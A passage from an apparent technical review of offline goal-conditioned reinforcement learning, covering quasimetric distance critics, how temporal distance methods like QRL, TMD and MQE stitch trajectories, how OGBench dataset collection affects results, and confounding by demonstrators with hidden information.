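The second term is an ordinary straight-line distance, which is the same in both directions, so any asymmetry comes from the first term. Suppose h is (5, 0) at the bottom of the hill and (0, 2) at the top, and e is the same at both, so the second term is zero. The distance up is the largest of 0, 5 − 0 and 0 − 2, which is 5. The distance down is the largest of 0, 0 − 5 and 2 − 0, which is 2.

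The triangle inequality holds for each coordinate of h because the drop from x to z, counting a rise as zero, cannot exceed the drop from x to y plus the drop from y to z. Taking the largest coordinate and adding a straight-line distance both preserve the inequality, so it holds for any network weights, even before training. *NFTR* (2026) relies only on this property to measure how much of a detour a waypoint would cause, and does not require the network to have learned accurate distances. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another design, Interval Quasimetric Embedding (IQE), which computes distances from the total length covered by sets of intervals.

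In the crossing example, no trajectory goes from s1 to g2. If a quasimetric network has learned a distance of one step from s1 to w and one step from w to g2, it cannot output more than two steps from s1 to g2. An inner-product critic has no such limit. But the quasimetric limit is only as accurate as the two distances it adds, and their meaning depends on the training objective.

### Shortest paths from single steps

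Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, train a quasimetric network without sampling later states from trajectories. Their method, quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), solves the following problem when every step costs 1:

maximize the average of d(s, g) over random states and goals, subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′.

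They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The links cannot stretch, so the shortest chain determines how far apart the objects can move.

The proof starts with a shortest route of k steps from s to g. Each step has a distance of at most 1, so the triangle inequality gives d(s, g) ≤ k. The shortest-route lengths also form a quasimetric that satisfies every constraint, so all pairs can reach their upper limits at once. Any solution with a smaller distance for some sampled pairs has a lower average, so maximizing the average gives the shortest-route lengths. The theorem assumes deterministic transitions, enough coverage of states and goals, and a search over all possible quasimetrics.

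In the fork, QRL gives a distance of two steps from A to G, through B, so the agent turns left. The demonstrator's 5% rate of going from B to G does not affect this distance, because a step recorded once imposes the same constraint as one recorded a thousand times. To choose actions, QRL also learns to predict the next state's representation, and its policy favors actions whose predicted next state is closest to the goal.

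The implementation brings back some dependence on how often a step was recorded, because it limits the average squared excess over one step to 0.0625 instead of limiting each step separately. A step that makes up one in a thousand recorded transitions could therefore have a distance almost 8 above its limit if no other step exceeded its own. The approximate guarantee that Wang and colleagues prove for trained networks does not cover this case, because it requires a small error on every step.

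Wang and colleagues tested the method on MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill. A random policy collected about 200,000 transitions on a grid of positions and velocities small enough to calculate the true distances exactly. The table gives control scores for nine goals, where 100 means perfect planning with full knowledge of the dynamics.

| Method | Ordinary critic | Quasimetric critic |
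|---|---|---|
| Contrastive RL | 53.8 | 72.3 |
| Q-learning | 22.1 | 85.5 |
| QRL | – | 85.6 |

The quasimetric raised the contrastive method's average score, but the size of the gain is uncertain because scores without it varied widely between runs. Even with the quasimetric, the contrastive method's learned values resembled those of the random driver. Both methods that aim for optimal values scored about 13 points higher than the contrastive method when all three used a quasimetric critic. QRL with a symmetric distance scored 73.3, so allowing distances to differ by direction mattered here.

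### Behavior distances obey the inequality too

A contrastive critic can also supply a quasimetric. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, start from the critic's optimal score, log [p(g | s) / p(g)]. The negative of this score is not a distance, because it generally isn't zero when s and g are the same state. Subtracting its value at g gives the successor distance:

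d(s, g) = log [ p(g | g) / p(g | s) ].

Here p(g | g) is the discounted probability of finding the agent at g if it starts there, and both probabilities count the present moment. The overall frequency p(g) cancels, so rare goals no longer get inflated scores. If H is the number of steps until the agent first reaches g, the distance simplifies to

d(s, g) = −log E[γ^H].

At γ = 0.9, an agent that is certain to reach the goal after k steps has a distance of 0.105k. The distance depends only on the first arrival, so an agent that reaches the goal at step ten has a distance of 1.05 whether it stays there or moves on.

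This distance obeys the triangle inequality for any fixed policy without memory, however bad the policy is. Once the agent reaches w, what it does next follows the same probabilities as if it had started there. Reaching w and then g takes H(s, w) + H(w, g) steps, and the first arrival at g can't come later than that. Therefore

E[γ^H(s, g)] ≥ E[γ^H(s, w)] · E[γ^H(w, g)],

and taking negative logarithms gives the inequality.

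In the fork, the behavior distance from the left turn at A to B is 0.105. From B to G it is −log(0.05 × 0.9) = 3.10, and from the left turn to G it is 3.21, the sum of the two. The inequality holds exactly, so it does nothing to shorten the distance. The detour has a distance of only 0.316, and the agent still takes it. (These figures count the first step as well, so they correspond to the fork's earlier values multiplied by one more factor of γ.)

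Wang and colleagues show that the value of a policy can violate the triangle inequality. Their counterexample uses a policy that changes with the goal. In a cycle of three states, the agent moves forward when its goal is the next state, but stays where it is when the goal is two states ahead. It therefore never reaches the second goal, even though two single moves would get it there. This does not contradict the result for a fixed policy.

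A mixture of demonstrators can also violate the triangle inequality. In the crossing example, the recorded distance from s1 to g2 is infinite, but the distances for its two parts are 0.105 and −log(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.799. A quasimetric network cannot represent all three distances. If it fits both parts exactly, it must output at most 0.904 for the whole, which is the distance under the memoryless average policy. The architecture can therefore stitch trajectories without making their values optimal. But training may also resolve the conflict by lengthening one of the parts.

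Contrastive metric distillation (CMD), the learning method from the 2024 paper, writes the critic as

f(s, a, g) = c(g) − d((s, a), g),

where d is a quasimetric network and c can be any function of the goal. It trains the critic with InfoNCE and then discards c. Although Myers and colleagues define the successor distance with a minimum over policies, the positive examples come from the data. CMD therefore estimates the behavior policy's distance. A two-step version trains an ordinary contrastive critic first and then fits a quasimetric network to it.

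In a two-dimensional navigation problem that required joining parts of different trajectories, CMD reached about 80% of goals, while the best earlier method reached about 50%. On the two large AntMaze datasets, the one-step version succeeded in 68.0% and 74.5% of attempts, compared with 48.6% and 54.1% for contrastive RL and 52.9% and 51.5% for QRL. So a behavior distance can be more useful in practice than an estimate of the optimal distance, even though the exact behavior distance leads to the wrong choice at the fork.

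### Separating choice from chance

Temporal metric distillation (TMD), introduced by Myers and colleagues in 2025, starts from the behavior distance and adds conditions that only an optimal distance satisfies. It treats a state–action pair (s, a) as another point in the space, where the agent is at s and has committed itself to a. Two operators change the distances:

- Action invariance, I, sets d(s, (s, a)) to 0 for every action and leaves all other distances alone.
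- The backup over dynamics, T, sets d((s, a), g) to −log E[e^(−d(s′, g))] − log γ, where the average is over the possible next states s′. Distances that start from a plain state do not change.

Action invariance expresses the agent's freedom to choose. Combined with the triangle inequality, it gives

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, (s, a)) + d((s, a), g) = d((s, a), g)

for every action a, so the distance from a state cannot exceed the distance after its best action. The behavior distance breaks this condition. At B, the distance to committing to the step toward G is −log 0.05 = 3.00, because the demonstrator makes that choice only 5% of the time. Setting this to zero reduces the distance from B to G from 3.10 to 0.105.

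The agent cannot choose between chance outcomes, so T averages over them. It averages e^(−d), which behaves like a probability, rather than the distance d. Suppose B has only one action, which leads to G with probability 5% and to X with probability 95%. The visited states would look the same as in the original fork, but no policy could improve the odds. The table gives the distance from B to G when each method's exact solution is available.

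| Method | 5% is a rare choice | 5% is luck |
|---|---|---|
| QRL, in steps | 1 | 1 |
| Successor distance of the behavior policy | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| TMD | 0.105 | 3.10 |

At γ = 0.9, a single certain step has a successor distance of 0.105. QRL therefore gives the correct distance when the 5% reflects a rare choice, but not when it reflects luck. The behavior policy's distance is correct only in the case of luck, and TMD's is correct in both cases. If the 5% is luck, a QRL agent at A still turns left and ends up at X 95% of the time, while a TMD agent takes the detour.

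At the original fork, action invariance and the triangle inequality are enough to correct the choice at A. The backup matters when a random transition is followed by a choice. Suppose a left turn leads with equal probability to B1 or B2, and at each of them the agent can step to G but the demonstrator rarely does. The best policy always reaches G in two steps, so the optimal distance is 0.211. The triangle inequality can use a path through only one of the two states, which gives −log(0.5 × 0.9) + 0.105 = 0.904. The backup accounts for both states and gives the optimal distance of 0.211.

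### The theorem and the loss

Theorem 3 of Myers and colleagues describes what happens when I, T and the triangle inequality apply repeatedly. An operator P enforces the inequality by replacing each distance with the shortest sum through an intermediate point:

(P d)(x, z) = min over y of [ d(x, y) + d(y, z) ].

Repeating P until nothing changes gives a quasimetric; this repeated version is written P∗. If C(β) is the successor distance of the behavior policy β, then

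(P∗ ∘ T ∘ I)^n C(β) → d∗ as n grows,

where d∗ is the optimal successor distance. The theorem holds for any behavior policy with full state and action coverage. The starting distances are never shorter than the optimal ones, and the proof shows that the process shortens them toward the only distance that all three operations leave unchanged. The combined operation does not shrink every error by a fixed factor, so the theorem gives no rate of convergence like the factor of γ per round for TD InfoNCE.

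In practice, a quasimetric network takes care of P, and training minimizes

L = L_NCE + ζ(L_I + L_T).

The contrastive loss L_NCE trains the network to identify which state–action pair led to a given goal. L_I penalizes nonzero distances from states to their state–action pairs. For each recorded step and goal, L_T uses

exp(d − d′) − d, with d = d((s, a), g) and d′ = d(s′, g) − log γ.

Training treats d′ as a fixed target. This loss, averaged over next states, is smallest when e^(−d) equals the average of e^(−d′), as T requires. The target comes from the network's own prediction at s′, so TMD still relies on TD learning, though less heavily.

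The weight ζ is 0.01 for locomotion in medium mazes and 0.1 elsewhere. In theory, training should gradually shift from the contrastive loss to the other two, because they move the learned distance away from the behavior distance. Myers and colleagues keep ζ constant, so the contrastive loss keeps pulling the learned distance back toward the behavior distance. At the fork, it pulls the distance after a left turn toward 3.21, while the exact constraints require at most 0.211. The agent turns left only if training brings this distance below the detour's 0.316. The theorem does not determine whether a given ζ achieves this.

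### Results on OGBench

TMD's clearest gains came on tasks that require stitching or involve chance. The table gives success rates as rounded percentages. In the "navigate" data, a noisy expert travels between random goals. In the "stitch" data, the expert makes only short trips. In the "explore" data, the robot moves in random directions that change frequently. In the "teleport" maze, an agent that enters a black hole comes out at one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end.

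| Task | TMD | CMD | Contrastive RL | QRL | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium, navigate | 94 | 92 | 95 | 88 | 96 (HIQL) |
| Ant, large, navigate | 82 | 84 | 83 | 75 | 91 (HIQL) |
| Ant, large, stitch | 37 | 29 | 11 | 18 | 67 (HIQL) |
| Humanoid, medium, stitch | 69 | 65 | 36 | 18 | 88 (HIQL) |
| Humanoid, large, stitch | 23 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 28 (HIQL) |
| Point, teleport, stitch | 29 | 16 | 4 | 9 | 44 (GCIVL) |
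| Ant, teleport, explore | 50 | 0 | 20 | 2 | 34 (HIQL) |
| Ant from images, giant, navigate | 40 | 37 | 47 | 0 | 6 (HIQL) |

The last column uses OGBench's reference scores because the TMD results table repeats some of one task's baseline scores in another task's row. HIQL is a hierarchical version of implicit Q-learning that first picks a nearby subgoal and then an action. GCIVL learns state values in a similar way, without the hierarchy.

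On the two ant navigation tasks with direct access to the state, TMD, CMD and contrastive RL performed almost equally well. On the large stitching dataset for the ant, success rose from 11% for contrastive RL to 29% for CMD and 37% for TMD. Most of that gain appeared with CMD, which adds the quasimetric but not the step toward optimality. On the large humanoid dataset, the larger increase was from CMD to TMD. CMD also uses a separate critic architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effects of the two added constraints.

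The teleport results, especially QRL's, fit the distinction between choice and chance. With stitching data for a simple point robot, QRL's reference score falls from 84% in an ordinary large maze to 9% in a teleport maze of the same size. TMD scores 29% in the teleport maze, but plain goal-conditioned cloning scores 31%. The results are therefore stronger evidence against treating chance outcomes as choices than for TMD's ability to find the best policy.

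HIQL or GCIVL beats TMD in six of the eight rows. HIQL's advantage may come from its subgoals as much as from its value estimates, since TMD extracts a single policy without a hierarchy.

Removing any component of TMD lowered success on the point-robot teleport task:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29.3% |
| Without the contrastive loss | 9.8% |
| Without action invariance | 13.3% |
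| Without the backup over dynamics | 18.5% |
| Without fixed training targets | 18.7% |

The contrastive loss contributed most, but it is also what ties the distance to the demonstrator. Replacing the special loss for T with squared error or cross-entropy roughly halved success.

### Backups over several steps

Multistep quasimetric estimation (MQE), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in November 2025, replaces the next state in TMD's backup with a waypoint k steps later in the same trajectory:

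e^(−d((s, a), g)) ← E[ γ^k · e^(−d(waypoint, g)) ].

In tasks with direct access to the state, the waypoint is the next state with probability 0.2; otherwise, MQE draws k from a geometric distribution with a mean of 20 steps and uses the sampled goal as the waypoint if k steps would go past it. As in VAST, longer jumps reduce the number of predictions that are built on other predictions. MQE keeps action invariance but drops the contrastive loss.

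Longer jumps also make the distance depend on the demonstrator's actions again. In the example with B1 and B2, a waypoint two steps after the left turn depends on the demonstrator's choice at B1 or B2. Only about a quarter of MQE's targets use a waypoint one step ahead, so the distance stays well above the optimal 0.211. MQE's theorem is therefore weaker than TMD's. It guarantees that, with a finite table and full support, the extracted policy is at least as good as the behavior policy. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) adds that MQE can be sensitive when the quasimetric assumption does not fit the problem.

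MQE nevertheless performed much better than TMD. Its success rate averaged 36.3% over 19 OGBench datasets, compared with 13.0% for TMD and 18.7% for HIQL. MQE reached 26.5% on the giant humanoid maze with stitching data, while TMD reached 6.3%. HIQL remained clearly better on several image-based manipulation tasks, including a button puzzle where it succeeded 60.1% of the time and MQE 17.9%.

The ablations on the giant humanoid maze suggest why the stronger theorem did not lead to the better method. Success was 0% with only single-step backups, 22.1% with only geometric jumps, and 26.5% with the full method, which mixes the two. Changing the action-invariance part of the loss lowered success to between 7.9% and 11.3%. A useful distance therefore needed both the long recorded segments and the correction for the demonstrator's choices.

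Zheng and colleagues also tested MQE on a real robot arm. They trained on BridgeData, a collection of household manipulation recordings, and specified each task with a goal image. The recordings contain individual pick-and-place motions but no trajectory that combines several of them. The table gives the number of complete successes in 15 attempts. TRA trains a policy on contrastively aligned representations without an explicit policy-improvement step.

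| Task | MQE | TRA | Implicit Q-learning | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object | 12 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Move two objects | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Move three objects | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move four objects | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a drawer | 12 | 11 | 5 | 10 |
| Open a drawer and put an object inside | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

MQE's lead on the combined tasks is evidence of stitching outside simulation, but two successes in 15 attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The comparison also did not include TMD, QRL or contrastive RL, so it does not show how much the quasimetric contributed or whether the learned distances were close to optimal.

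### What full coverage would require

TMD's theorem requires data on every available action in every state. This is possible in a small grid, but a robot arm with six joints and ten speed settings per joint has a million possible actions in each state, and a person demonstrating a task uses few of them.

Actions missing from the data can cause errors in TMD's distances. L_I pairs states with actions from other examples in the batch and sets the distance from each state to the resulting state-action pair to zero, even when no demonstrator took that action in that state. L_T cannot correct the distance from such a pair to the goal, because the data contain no next state for it. If the network underestimates this distance, the triangle inequality also shortens the distance to the goal from the state, and possibly from other states that lead there. TMD's behavior-cloning term does not prevent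 this, because it applies only to the policy.

QRL needs data that contains the steps of the shortest route, but not every possible action. If the step from B to G were missing at the fork, the exact solution would give A a distance of three steps, through the detour. A network can sometimes fill such gaps. On MountainCar, QRL scored about ten points higher on the nine goals than perfect planning with only the recorded transitions, which scored 75.9.

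Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026) point out in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* that QRL leaves the network to infer how distances change along unrecorded motions. Their method, ReQRL, fits a linear model of the robot's motion and uses it to estimate where sequences of actions could lead. These estimates constrain how quickly the distance can change in each direction, including directions in which no single action can move the robot, such as sideways for a car.

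With stitching data for a humanoid in a large maze, ReQRL succeeded in 89% of attempts and QRL in 3%. Much of this difference may come from ReQRL's hierarchical policy. The method from *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a closer comparison because it is also hierarchical, but it assumes that the robot can move equally fast in every direction. It succeeded in 63% of attempts when Yamada and colleagues ran it.

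ReQRL assumes deterministic dynamics, so it does not solve the problem of luck at B. It also depends on coverage, because it infers the walls of a maze from the positions in the data. If the demonstrators never entered a large open area, the method can mistake the area's edge for a wall.

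## How the way data were collected changes results

A dataset's coverage is the set of states and actions it contains. Its behavior quality is how reliably and quickly its trajectories reach goals. The behavior value depends on both, while the estimates of an ideal optimal-value method depend only on coverage. The table shows what happens at the fork when the demonstrator continues from B to G more or less often.

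| Visits to B that go on to G | Behavior value of left | Best value of left using recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.855 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 0.045 | 0.9 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The first two datasets have the same coverage and differ only in behavior quality. Because the detour is worth 0.81, that difference is enough to change which route a contrastive critic ranks higher. The third dataset lacks the step from B to G, so no method can identify the short route from the data alone.

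With limited data, rare steps are a problem for optimal-value methods too. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wibault, Goldie and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound on a policy's error that grows with √(κ/N), where N is the size of the dataset and κ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the pair occurs under the best policy to how often it appears in the data. At B this ratio is 20 if the best policy and the demonstrator reach B equally often, so twenty times as much data would offset the demonstrator's habit.

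### How OGBench makes its datasets

In *OGBench*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) generate all their data with programs, so they can change how the robot behaves without changing the task. For the ant mazes, they train one policy to walk in a given direction, let a controller choose the directions, and add random noise to the actions.

| Dataset | What the robot does | Size in the large ant maze |
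|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Travels to one random goal after another | 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps |
| Stitch | Travels to a goal at most four maze cells away | 5,000 trajectories of 200 steps |
| Explore | Walks in a random direction that changes every ten steps, with five times as much action noise | 10,000 trajectories of 500 steps |

The navigate and stitch datasets contain the same number of steps by a walker of the same skill, so they differ mainly in trajectory length. The explore data have poor behavior quality but wide coverage.

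For the robot-arm tasks, the "play" datasets come from scripted experts that follow a prepared plan without reacting to the current state. Their noise is correlated over time, which makes the movements look natural. The "noisy" datasets come from experts that do react to the current state, with larger noise that is independent at each step. Each trajectory in these datasets has a single, randomly drawn noise level, so some are noisier than others.

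### Long trajectories and short ones

The table gives success rates in percent for the large ant maze, averaged over five goals. GCIQL is the goal-conditioned version of implicit Q-learning.

| Method | Navigate | Stitch | Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive RL | 83 | 11 | 0 |
| QRL | 75 | 18 | 0 |
| GCIQL | 34 | 7 | 0 |
| GCIVL | 16 | 18 | 10 |
| HIQL | 91 | 67 | 4 |
| Cloning | 24 | 3 | 0 |

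Contrastive RL loses 87% of its success rate when the trajectories become short. QRL and GCIQL, which are both designed to estimate optimal values, lose 76% and 79%. Most of contrastive RL's drop therefore can't be attributed to its estimating the behavior policy's value.

Park and colleagues conclude that methods that fit the optimal value stitch better, citing HIQL. But GCIVL, which is nearly HIQL without the hierarchy, reaches only 18% on the stitch data, so the subgoals probably account for most of HIQL's lead.

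Other robots give a different picture. Each cell shows the success rate on navigate data and then on stitch data.

| Maze | Contrastive RL | QRL | GCIQL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, large | 39 → 0 | 86 → 84 | 34 → 31 | 29 → 7 |
| Ant, medium | 95 → 53 | 88 → 59 | 71 → 29 | 29 → 45 |
| Ant from images, medium | 94 → 69 | 0 → 0 | 11 → 2 | 11 → 67 |
| Humanoid, medium | 60 → 36 | 21 → 18 | 27 → 12 | 8 → 29 |

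The point robot provides the best evidence for behavior-policy dependence. It is very easy to control, so a failure is more likely to come from choosing the wrong route. In the large maze, the scores of QRL and GCIQL hardly change, while the score of contrastive RL drops to zero, as it also does in the medium and giant mazes. The crossing example predicts this result when no recorded trajectory connects the start with the goal.

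Trajectory length distorts the estimates in a second way. When a randomly drawn future moment lies beyond the end of a trajectory, OGBench's implementation uses the last recorded state instead. At γ = 0.99, this happens for about 10% of positive examples when trajectories have 1,000 steps and about 43% when they have 200. The critic therefore learns as if the behavior policy stopped at the end of each trajectory, when only the recording did.

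Policy training also differs between datasets. With navigate data, the policy trains only on goals from later in the same trajectory. With stitch data, half of its goals are random states from the whole dataset, and with explore data all of them are. Park and colleagues also tune the weight of the cloning term separately for each dataset, and for contrastive RL in the ant mazes it falls from 0.1 to 0.003 on explore data. Comparing the same method on two datasets therefore also means comparing two ways of extracting a policy.

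Short trajectories can contain all the steps needed to reach a distant goal, and a planner can learn to join them. In *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025) train a diffusion model, a network that gradually turns random noise into realistic data, on short pieces of trajectories. To plan a long route, the model generates several overlapping pieces at once, adjusting each to fit its neighbors and fixing the first to the start and the last to the goal. On three point-maze datasets made to test stitching, this planner succeeded in every attempt, while the imitation method RvS succeeded in 17%, 1% and 3% of attempts.

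### When training goals are too far away

Cloning does better in three of the four mazes above when the trajectories are short, and with images its score rises from 11% to 67%. The behavior value can't explain this, because cloning has no critic. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) offer a likely reason in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*. Training a policy on distant goals can make it worse at reaching nearby ones.

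One experiment varied the distance of the training goals while keeping the difficulty of the test fixed. During the test, a perfect planner gave the policy a series of subgoals, always the same small number of steps away. On four robot-arm tasks, policies trained by cloning performed much worse as the training goals moved further away. Policies trained with a value function declined less, and how much less depended on the training objective.

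The explanation depends on how much information a goal gives about the action that preceded it. At the fork, the next state shows exactly which way the demonstrator turned. If both routes always ended at G, seeing the agent at G much later would give no information about the turn. A policy trained mostly on such goals gains little from using its goal input, and Zhou and colleagues found that it becomes less sensitive to the goal, even when the goal is close by. They prove that with a memoryless behavior policy, the information a goal gives about the action never increases with distance. It decreases when different trajectories merge, for example because a demonstrator corrects an earlier mistake or because three objects can be moved in any of six orders.

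In OGBench, cloning draws its goals evenly from the rest of the trajectory, so cutting the maximum trajectory length from 1,000 steps to 200 brings the training goals closer. This could explain the improvements in cloning scores. Cloning got worse in the large ant and point mazes, where the test goals are further away, perhaps because the benefit of closer goals did not make up for the lack of long routes.

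Random goals are even worse for this purpose, since a state from an unrelated trajectory gives no information about the recorded action. Zhou and colleagues replaced a quarter, half or three quarters of the training goals with random states, and all the algorithms they tested performed worse. OGBench replaces half of the goals on its stitch datasets. Park and colleagues found that this worked better than the alternative on those datasets, presumably because the policy needs some way to practice on distant goals, but it may partly explain why so many methods do badly on them.

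Changing only how the policy is trained can greatly change results on a fixed dataset. Zhou and colleagues added a training term that makes the full policy respond to state changes the same way as a policy trained only on nearby goals. Success rose from 40% to 57% with two cubes and from 4% to 30% with three. A low score on a dataset is therefore weak evidence that the critic is poor, unless the policy extraction is known to be good.

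### Enough coverage, but no success

Poor coverage doesn't explain the zeros on explore data, because the dataset's ten thousand aimless walks contain what an agent needs to cross the maze. In *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026) report 72% on the same dataset with their method, GITA, and 62% with an earlier method, OTA.

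Both methods keep HIQL's hierarchy and change how it learns the values for choosing subgoals. HIQL updates a state's value from the next state. OTA uses the state k steps later and counts the whole jump as a single step, with one discount. This matters because discounting makes distant states hard to tell apart. Suppose a subgoal is Δ steps closer to a goal that is d steps away. In the idealized model of Dutenhefner and colleagues, its value exceeds that of the current state by

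γ^((d−Δ)/k) · (1 − γ^(Δ/k)) / (1−γ).

The table gives this difference at γ = 0.99 for a subgoal 25 steps closer to the goal. Values range from −100 to 0.

| Distance to the goal | Jumps of 1 step | Jumps of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 17.3 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.0012 | 0.93 |

With single steps, a difference of 0.0012 is too small to distinguish from the network's errors. Longer jumps make it detectable but make differences near the goal harder to distinguish. The best jump length is roughly −d · log γ, where d is the number of steps to the goal, or about ten steps when d = 1,000 and γ = 0.99. GITA therefore trains one value function for many jump lengths k and combines the results, giving most weight to the lengths for which a subgoal is estimated to be a clear improvement.

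On the large ant maze, GITA scores 91% with navigate data, 86% with stitch data and 72% with explore data, while HIQL scores 91%, 67% and 4%. Much of the apparent sensitivity to how the data were collected was therefore an inability to rank states that are far apart. That inability can't explain all of the sensitivity, because QRL learns distances without discounting and still scored zero on the explore data.

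GITA's learned distances also depend on the policy that collected the data, as Dutenhefner and colleagues acknowledge. Its jumps, like MQE's, follow the demonstrator's route. If that policy wanders, changing direction every ten steps, it makes little progress in twenty. GITA's loss reduces this dependence by favoring jumps that turned out well, but it also treats lucky outcomes as if they resulted from skill.

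Contrastive RL's score of zero on the explore data could come from low values under the wandering policy that collected the data, from the difficulty of ranking distant states, or from training the policy only on random goals. GITA's result rules out missing coverage as the cause, but none of these three explanations.

### Taking the noise away

The opposite case is an expert that makes no mistakes. Park and colleagues varied the amount of random noise in their scripted experts' actions on two tasks, picking and placing a single cube and solving a nine-button puzzle. On the cube task, success fell from 99% to 6% when they removed all the noise.

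Among the six methods in the benchmark, only GCIQL scores 99% on the standard noisy dataset for this task. GCIVL is next at 71%, and contrastive RL scores 38%. The drop was therefore most likely measured with GCIQL, which aims to estimate the optimal value. Removing the noise made the demonstrator better but the learner much worse, so behavior quality cannot explain the drop. The data lost coverage. An expert without noise takes nearly the same action every time it is in a given state, so a critic has nothing to compare that action with, and the policy gets no examples of recovering from small errors. Plain cloning scores 6% on the play version of the task and 8% on the noisy version, so a score of 6% is about what one would expect if the critic had stopped contributing anything.

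Park and colleagues suggest that people collecting data for real robots may need to prioritize coverage well above optimal behavior, but this seems too simple given the rest of their results. The table compares the play and noisy datasets.

| Task | Contrastive RL, play | Contrastive RL, noisy | GCIQL, play | GCIQL, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 19 | 38 | 68 | 99 |
| Two cubes | 10 | 2 | 40 | 23 |
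| Cube, drawer, window and locks | 19 | 1 | 51 | 26 |
| Nine-button puzzle | 3 | 30 | 95 | 94 |

The two kinds of value again respond alike to the noisy data, which help both methods with one cube and hurt both in the next two tasks. The harm may arise because larger noise spoils more of the long sequences that those two tasks require. The methods differ only on the puzzle. GCIQL solves it with either dataset, so the play data must have had enough coverage, but contrastive RL does ten times better with the noisy data. That would fit a critic misled by the hidden plans of the play experts. However, the cloning term also had about thirty times less weight on the noisy datasets for both methods, so contrastive RL may have done worse on the play data because this term held it too close to the demonstrator.

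### The same steps in different trajectories

A cleaner experiment would keep every recorded step and change only which steps belong to the same trajectory. An easy way to do this is to cut each trajectory in the navigate dataset into five pieces, which gives 5,000 trajectories of 200 steps, the same number and length as in the stitch dataset. Apart from a few transitions lost at the cuts, coverage and the demonstrator's skill would stay the same. QRL and GCIQL learn from single steps, so their scores should barely change, provided their training goals stay the same. Any drop in contrastive RL's score would then come from the shorter trajectories.

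To test whether a value estimate reflects the demonstrator's intentions, a researcher must swap the ends of trajectories that pass through the same state. In the extended fork, 5% of the trajectories from A and 95% of those from E continue from B to G. If the researcher shuffles what happens after B, half of each group reaches G. Each step still appears in the data as often as before, but the Monte Carlo value of turning left at A rises from 0.045 to 0.45. The optimal value stays at 0.9, and a TD estimate that redraws its next action from the average policy stays at 0.45.

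The point mazes would suit this test, because the state is only two coordinates and trajectories often pass close to one another. Where they don't quite meet, the simulator can restart from the exact position of one trajectory and continue toward the goal of another. The policy's training goals and the weight of the cloning term would have to stay fixed. An even better test would bypass the policy and check whether each critic ranks actions in the order of the true shortest routes.

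The same procedure can join the short pieces of the stitch dataset into trajectories of 1,000 steps. On the large point maze, contrastive RL scores 0% with the short pieces and 39% with the navigate dataset. If joining the pieces raised the score to about 39%, the trajectory structure would explain the failure. If the score stayed near zero with the policy training held fixed, the cause would have to be some other difference between the datasets, such as the demonstrator's routes.

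## Demonstrators who know more than the learner

Swapping the ends of trajectories changes what the demonstrator seems to do next, but each recorded step still shows correctly where its action leads. If the demonstrator acted on information missing from the data, the recorded steps can be misleading about where actions lead, too. A simplified version of the windy corridor task that Huang and colleagues use shows how this happens.

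An agent stands in a corridor beside lava, with the goal one step ahead. The wind is favorable half the time and changes at random after every step. In an unfavorable wind, a step forward ends in the lava. The demonstrator can feel the wind, so it steps forward when the wind is favorable and waits when it isn't. The data do not include the wind. In 100 visits, the demonstrator waits 50 times and steps forward 50 times, and every step forward reaches the goal. A learner that steps forward without being able to feel the wind will reach the goal only half the time.

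The wind is an unobserved confounder, a variable missing from the data that affects both the choice of action and its outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that such variables create associations in the data that differ from the action's causal effect. In the corridor, a recorded step forward is a sign of favorable wind but does not cause it.

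### Observed and imposed actions

The observed transition, P(s′ | s, a), is how often s′ came next when the demonstrator chose a. The imposed transition, P_a(s′ | s), is how often s′ comes next if someone takes action a regardless of the hidden circumstances. When a is a step forward and s′ is the goal, the observed probability is 1 and the imposed probability is 0.5. The learner needs the imposed probability because its policy can't respond to the wind, but a contrastive critic learns from the observed one.

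The critic's value estimates are therefore wrong even for the behavior policy. The table gives each action's value at γ = 0.9 if the demonstrator takes over afterwards.

| First action | Value in the data | Value if imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Step forward | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0.818 | 0.818 |

The value of waiting depends on the demonstrator's own value, V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9V, which gives V = 0.909. Waiting takes one step, so its value is 0.9 × 0.909 = 0.818. The critic ranks stepping forward first, although waiting for the demonstrator to take over would be better.

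Copying the demonstrator doesn't help either. A learner that steps forward half the time, as in the data, ends up in the lava in half its attempts, while the demonstrator always reaches the goal.

Here the critic overvalues a short route, whereas at the fork it undervalued one. If a safe detour takes five steps, it is worth 0.656, the most the learner can achieve. The critic gives stepping forward a value of 1, which no policy available to the learner can reach, so an agent that follows the critic walks into the wind.

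### Bounding what the data cannot show

If the hidden variable is drawn afresh at every step, an exact formula connects the two transitions. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, shows that the imposed transition is an average over the recorded steps in which each step has the weight

P(a | s) / P(a | s, u),

where u is the hidden variable. Suppose a less careful demonstrator steps forward in 90% of favorable winds and 10% of unfavorable ones, or 50% of the time overall. In its data, 90% of steps forward succeed. The successes get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and the failures a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, so each group makes up half of the weighted total. But the learner cannot calculate these weights without knowing the wind, and a larger dataset would not reveal it.

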